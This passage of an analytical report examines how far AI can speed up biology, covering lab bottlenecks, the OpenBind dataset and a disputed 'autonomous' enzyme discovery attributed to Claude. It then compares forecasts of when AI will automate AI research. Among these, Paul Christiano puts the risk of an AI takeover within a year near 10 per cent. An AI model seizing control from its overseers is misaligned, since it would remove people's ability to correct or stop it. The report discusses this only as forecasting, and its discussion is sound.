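| Laboratory share | Gain if the rest is 10 times faster | Gain if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 40% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

The 40 per cent is only an illustration, and the real share varies widely. Finding a better way to read sequence alignments may take hardly any laboratory work, while building a collection of RNA structures is almost all laboratory work.

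AI has also reduced the number of experiments needed in protein design, whereas the formula treats that number as fixed. Finding out whether a designed protein folds as intended takes months at best and can cost thousands of dollars, according to Outeiral. AlphaFold 2 let designers discard many likely failures before testing, and he says the success rate of the designs they tested rose about tenfold within months. If AI halved the number of cycles in the example above and also shortened each one, the project would finish more than four times sooner.

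That saving is largest when the aim is to find one molecule that works. A team building a training set cannot skip most of the measurements, because they are what it is trying to produce. It can choose more informative measurements, but a model also has to learn from molecules that bind badly.

### Producing data for AI

OpenBind, a British-led consortium, is trying to build the missing collection of drug-binding data. Its robots soak protein crystals in candidate compounds, and X-rays from Diamond Light Source, the UK's national synchrotron, show where each compound binds. The consortium also measures how strongly the compounds bind. Mohammed AlQuraishi says in Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone* (2026) that drug research has no equivalent of the structures that made AlphaFold 2 possible.

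OpenBind's first release, in May 2026, contained 925 binding events from 699 compounds, with binding strengths for 601 of them, according to the University of Leeds' *OpenBind's First Public Release* (2026). All the compounds bind to one protein from EV-A71, a virus that causes hand, foot and mouth disease. The University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model* calls this one of the largest public datasets for a single protein target, which shows how little public data there is.

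Data on many compounds tested against one protein are useful for learning why similar drugs bind differently, but much less useful for learning about unfamiliar pockets. OpenBind plans to add more proteins and to hold blind contests in which models predict its new results before they are published.

Diamond Light Source says OpenBind generated 800 measurements in seven months, or about 26 a week, when datasets of this size used to take years. At full scale, the project aims for a couple of thousand new complexes a week, according to Outeiral. At that rate, about 75 times the early one, it would take less than two and a half years to produce as many structures as the PDB now holds. But many of the new structures would show the same proteins with different compounds. The early rate may also make the project look faster than it is, since Rosetta Commons' *OpenBind releases initial structure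 and affinity dataset for structure-based machine learning* (2026) notes that the structures build on earlier work by an antiviral research consortium.

The cost of each new measurement is unclear. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (2026) reports that the British government has invested £8 million in OpenBind. That is almost £9,000 for each of the 925 binding events, but the money also paid for a pipeline that should make later measurements cheaper.

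Other projects collect more data with less detail. Leash Bio attaches a DNA tag to each of a very large number of small molecules, mixes them with a protein and reads the tags of those that stick. According to Outeiral, this shows whether a molecule binds, but provides no structure and little information about how strongly it binds. The tag can also interfere with binding, so some molecules that would bind appear not to. A-Alpha Bio uses yeast cells to measure how proteins bind one another, and has worked mainly on antibodies. In Outeiral's experience, large datasets are often of poor quality, and consortia can lose momentum when interest or grant money runs out.

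Robots suit work like OpenBind's, which repeats the same procedure thousands of times. Most biology experiments are less uniform. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, says in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that robots would have to handle the "fiddly one-off experimental tasks" that a good student does almost by instinct, and are not close to doing so. Anthropic is working on ways for AI agents to operate physical devices safely. For now, people carry out all the experiments in its biology laboratory, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

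### Could AI speed up biology tenfold?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2024 essay that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, a tenfold acceleration (quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, 2026). In the 12-month example, making everything outside the laboratory ten times faster makes the whole process only 2.2 times faster. To reach a tenfold acceleration, the laboratory work would also have to become ten times faster, or AI would have to make most of it unnecessary.

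Whether that is plausible depends on the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more research people get done with better thinking but the same equipment. These returns can be high when analysis is holding up a project. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, is using Claude for analysis, annotation and coordination, tasks that Fortune reports can stretch research over years.

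Success rates can also be high when AI chooses what to test. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed proteins to bind 15 targets with little human help after the first instructions. More than 20 per cent of the designs worked, but the rate ranged from 90 per cent for some targets to zero for others, and most of the targets were extensively studied standard benchmarks. At a 20 per cent success rate, a laboratory can expect about one working design in every five it tests, but a better average does not help with a target for which every design fails.

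Sometimes a prediction can replace an experiment. Isomorphic Labs tested AlphaFold 3 on TIM-3, a protein of interest in cancer treatment, using three drug-like molecules whose bound structures were not in its training data. The model found the previously unknown pocket where they bind and placed them almost exactly as the experiments had. It also predicted that the pocket would be flat and open without them. The company chose this example itself, and AlphaFold 3's results on other unfamiliar molecules are much less reliable. But a successful prediction takes seconds, while the experiment takes months or years.

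The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a test in which Claude analysed a chemical sample in under 25 minutes, while the laboratory's finished report had arrived four days after the first measurement. A fairer comparison is with a chemist, who needs only about 30 minutes to an hour to do the analysis by hand. Most of the four days must have gone on something else, so a faster analysis alone would have shortened the wait very little.

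Sceptics can also point to the record of earlier tools. OpenAI, which has an interest in selling AI to biologists, acknowledges that biomedical research has become steadily less productive despite great advances in what biologists can do. Researchers call this trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). It is a reason to doubt that a tenfold improvement in one step of drug development would bring anything close to a tenfold increase in new drugs. It doesn't show that better tools are useless, since productivity might have fallen further without them.

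Predicting how a drug binds is only an early step in developing it. Isomorphic Labs itself calls structural understanding "just a part of the picture". Doramapimod binds its target strongly and chemists understand why, yet it failed in clinical trials. A drug can fail because it harms patients or because blocking its target does not treat the disease, and a perfect model of the binding pocket would not show either problem. Even a much cleverer researcher would have to wait to see whether patients improve.

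### The disputed enzyme discovery

Anthropic's most prominent biological result so far is in dispute. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* said that Claude had made the discovery autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The scientists had asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that they gathered more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to about 20. An agent noticed a stretch of DNA that repeats at regular intervals beside one of the genes, in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence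 system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes "essentially the same finding". His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He put drafts of his dissertation and other material into his private Claude account. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

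Mestre told CNN that he cannot show Anthropic deliberately took his work. He suggests that information about it may have reached the model during training. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the word "autonomous" implies. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the six people who wrote Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists.

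*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, says the agents' transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. It links this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the agent saw the pattern in the data, but it doesn't rule out that training influenced which genes looked promising. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre shared his work, though an older model might fail simply because it is less capable.

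Even if Anthropic's account is right, the AI accelerated only the search. The company says an expert would need weeks or months to do what the agents did in 21 hours. The agents searched sequence databases, which Yoon and colleagues say double every four years, much faster than the PDB. The result therefore supports the optimistic case for problems where plenty of data already exists and people lack the time to examine it.

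The laboratory work has only begun. Perfil reports that Anthropic's scientists looked at data from a 2022 experiment and found small RNA molecules that came from the repeats, then confirmed that *E. coli* bacteria also make them when given the repeated DNA. They have not shown that the enzyme works or that it uses those molecules. Amodei called the finding "preliminary" but said it might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results do not demonstrate gene editing.

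Gustavo Sudre of King's College London says most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge". If the search would have taken a person two months and the experiments needed to understand ART take two years, cutting the search to a day would shorten the project by about 8 per cent.

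## What do forecasters expect, and how good is their record?

Some forecasters think AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, while the median expert on one large panel expects general AI around 2050. Different definitions account for a few years of the gap. Much of the rest comes from disagreement about how much AI will speed up its own development, which nobody has a track record of predicting. Over the past 18 months, most forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and revenue. This is a reason to doubt the latest dates, but a weaker reason to believe the earliest ones, which depend heavily on METR's estimate for a single company.

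### Why the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought the group's dates forward on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. All six forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. A company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

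METR's report was their biggest reason. From its figures, they calculate that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
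|---|---|
| Full model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple growth model | Some time in 2027 |
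| Extending staff's own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. The full model includes it, but its February date is the least convincing. The forecasters got that date by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, which were rare, extreme cases. If something happens that a model treated as so unlikely, the model may be wrong in ways that also affect the few simulations that match. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. The date also moves later if they also require the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May.

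### What could break the extrapolation

METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were only 1.3 times the old one. If AI caused 80 per cent of that acceleration, it would have sped up progress only 1.24-fold. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for this year, so most of the surprise behind the new forecast would disappear.

Anthropic may also be unusual. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's and found only a small increase in its rate of progress. OpenAI's staff still found AI valuable, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. If AI helps both companies but only Anthropic has clearly accelerated, the cause may be specific to Anthropic, such as catching up with its rivals.

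The methods in the table are not independent either, because several use Anthropic's data. The company's chart of AI's share of its research is a risky basis for predicting full automation, because that stage had not begun. Naam points out that the chart showed AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of research tasks, but completing none autonomously.

Small differences in the starting figures also matter a great deal. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published a simple calculation for an easier milestone, the automated coder. A leading company would then rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If *u* is the factor by which AI speeds up coding today, the calculation assumes that the gain, *u* − 1, doubles every *d* months until the factor reaches *U*:

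months remaining = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present factor of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final factor of 20. The gain then has to double about 4.2 times, which takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. If the present factor were 4, as Anthropic's staff had reported in April, the date would be September 2027. At 1.2, the top of the range in an earlier METR study, it would be May 2029. The result therefore moves by 20 months depending on a number that nobody has measured well. (METR thought its own figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.)

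If companies or governments slowed development on purpose, the predicted events would also not happen as forecast, but this would not make the forecasts wrong because they exclude that case.

### Other forecasts

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave even more urgent odds in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026). Speaking for himself, he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. Mother Jones reports that even among people who worry about such a takeover, most expect the danger to be a few years away.

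Zvi thinks the AI Futures Project has gone slightly too far. If nobody slows down AI development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. He also asks why people needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months.

Jack Clark gave his odds in May, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has not published a probability, but in *Research acceleration* it set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company can set a target it doesn't expect to meet, so this date is not directly comparable with forecasts.

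The later dates come mainly from larger groups. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and also surveys people with strong forecasting records. It published its latest results in June 2026 as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The website Metaculus combines its users' predictions. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together two individual forecasters, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil.

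| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
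| Zvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that builds its successor without human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
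| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

### Different milestones or different views?

The two dates from Metaculus users are about four years apart, which gives a rough idea of how much the definition matters. The later milestone is harder partly because it also requires skill with robots, which an AI researcher would not need.

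Different definitions cannot explain why the AI Futures Project's forecast is earlier than the expert panel's. Lifland and colleagues count AI as able to automate white-collar work only once it beats top experts at virtually all tasks, and they think this might well happen before 2028. The panel's median forecast is 2050 for an easier milestone, beating 90 per cent of professionals in each occupation.

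Timing explains some of this gap. The panel answered about six months before METR's report, which led Eli Lifland to move his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The panel's question also includes scenarios in which governments slow AI down. But even if these two differences accounted for five or ten years of the gap, more than a decade would remain.

Kokotajlo and Erdil are forecasting the same milestone by the same date, so their disagreement is not about definitions. Patel says they mainly disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce such AI before 2029. Neither considered the gap between 20 per cent and more than 50 per cent very large, and both agreed that society needs a plan in either case. Without an early explosion, the wait could be long, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

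Naam disagrees even more directly about the feedback loop. He expects AI to improve itself without people at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough. He could therefore accept an automated AI researcher in 2028 and still reject most of what the AI Futures Project expects to follow. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and computing power, Toby Ord said he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Neither forecast gives a date for superintelligence. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) falls between the two camps and expects superintelligence by 2030.

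### How *AI 2027* has held up

*AI 2027* depicts a faster timeline than its main author, Kokotajlo, expected when it came out. His median for an intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028, and other members of the team had later dates, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The post suggested reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast" version of events.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 per cent of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. If that pace continued, they wrote, the rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, not during 2027. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent, and by August they gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

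These averages combine very different results. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI's boost to research, the measure that matters most for recursive self-improvement, was only 17 per cent of the predicted level. Naam adds that the scenario's estimate of the length of real research tasks AI could complete was more than 100 times too high. But the scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

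Early in the year, the estimated boost to research was far behind the scenario, but in November the same group put it five months ahead. AI's contribution may have grown very quickly in between, the first estimate may have been too low, or METR's may have been too high. Outsiders can't tell which until Anthropic publishes more evidence.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved in both directions, although the milestone has changed too:

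| When he made the forecast | Milestone | His central date |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. A significant reason was that the new model predicted AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. If METR's estimate is right, that change was a mistake, because AI has already sped up research more than the new model predicted.

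Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give two reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* for the first move back to earlier dates. New measurements led them to conclude that METR's time horizons had been doubling faster than they thought, about every four months on Kokotajlo's estimate instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also judged that an automated coder would need a horizon of one year, rather than the three he had previously assumed, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

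A good forecaster should change a forecast when new evidence arrives, and the group published its reasons each time. But these dates can mislead without their ranges. In August, Lifland's median for an automated coder was January 2030, with a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it would take until after October 2070. With that much uncertainty, a single surprising report can move the median by years in either direction.

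Greenblatt's views have changed in a similar way. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his odds of fully automated AI research before 2028, because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress. He thought full automation that soon would probably require a breakthrough that broke the trend. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he admitted a clear error about the kind of work AI already did best, programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check. He had expected AI's 50 per cent time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, but it was around 20 times as long. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, he put the horizon at only a half to a third of METR's figure.

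### Panels that expected too little

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025. He predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. The best score reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23 per cent by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast. AI reached 53 per cent a year early. Most forecasters expected METR's 80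 per cent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April.

Forecasters' largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result. Todd had given this only a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

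Forecasters also underestimated revenue, so these misses do not all come from benchmarks improving faster than real abilities. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. But the same panels were right about the wider economy, where most forecasters expected no large effects on growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none.

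Leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, though Todd thinks only by a little. He suggests treating their six-month predictions as applying to the next six to 18 months. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will soon provide a larger test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why Greenblatt thought this unlikely. He credits Anthropic with making predictions at all, but would have liked them to be more precise.

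None of this tests anyone's judgement about an intelligence explosion, because there has never been one. The panel's errors on short-term questions are a good reason to move its median of 2050 earlier, but we can't tell from them how much earlier. A forecaster can underestimate next year's mathematics scores and still be right that automated research will run short of computing power.

Political forecasts have a worse record than technical ones. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents, but his forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed. The main condition for the 2027 dates, that nobody deliberately slows development, is political, so even a forecaster with an excellent technical record may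 not know whether it will hold.

### The record in protein science

Forecasts about protein models have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic, and the forecasters' reasons were often more useful than their dates. In 2008, CASP's organisers were too pessimistic about models based on data alone. After AlphaFold 2's success, Jumper and colleagues were right to expect progress on protein complexes, and Bouatta and colleagues were right to doubt progress on RNA, because so few RNA structures were known. In 2023, Pak and colleagues similarly saw that a shortage of measurements was holding back predictions of how mutations affect stability, but they did not expect experimenters to end the shortage so quickly.
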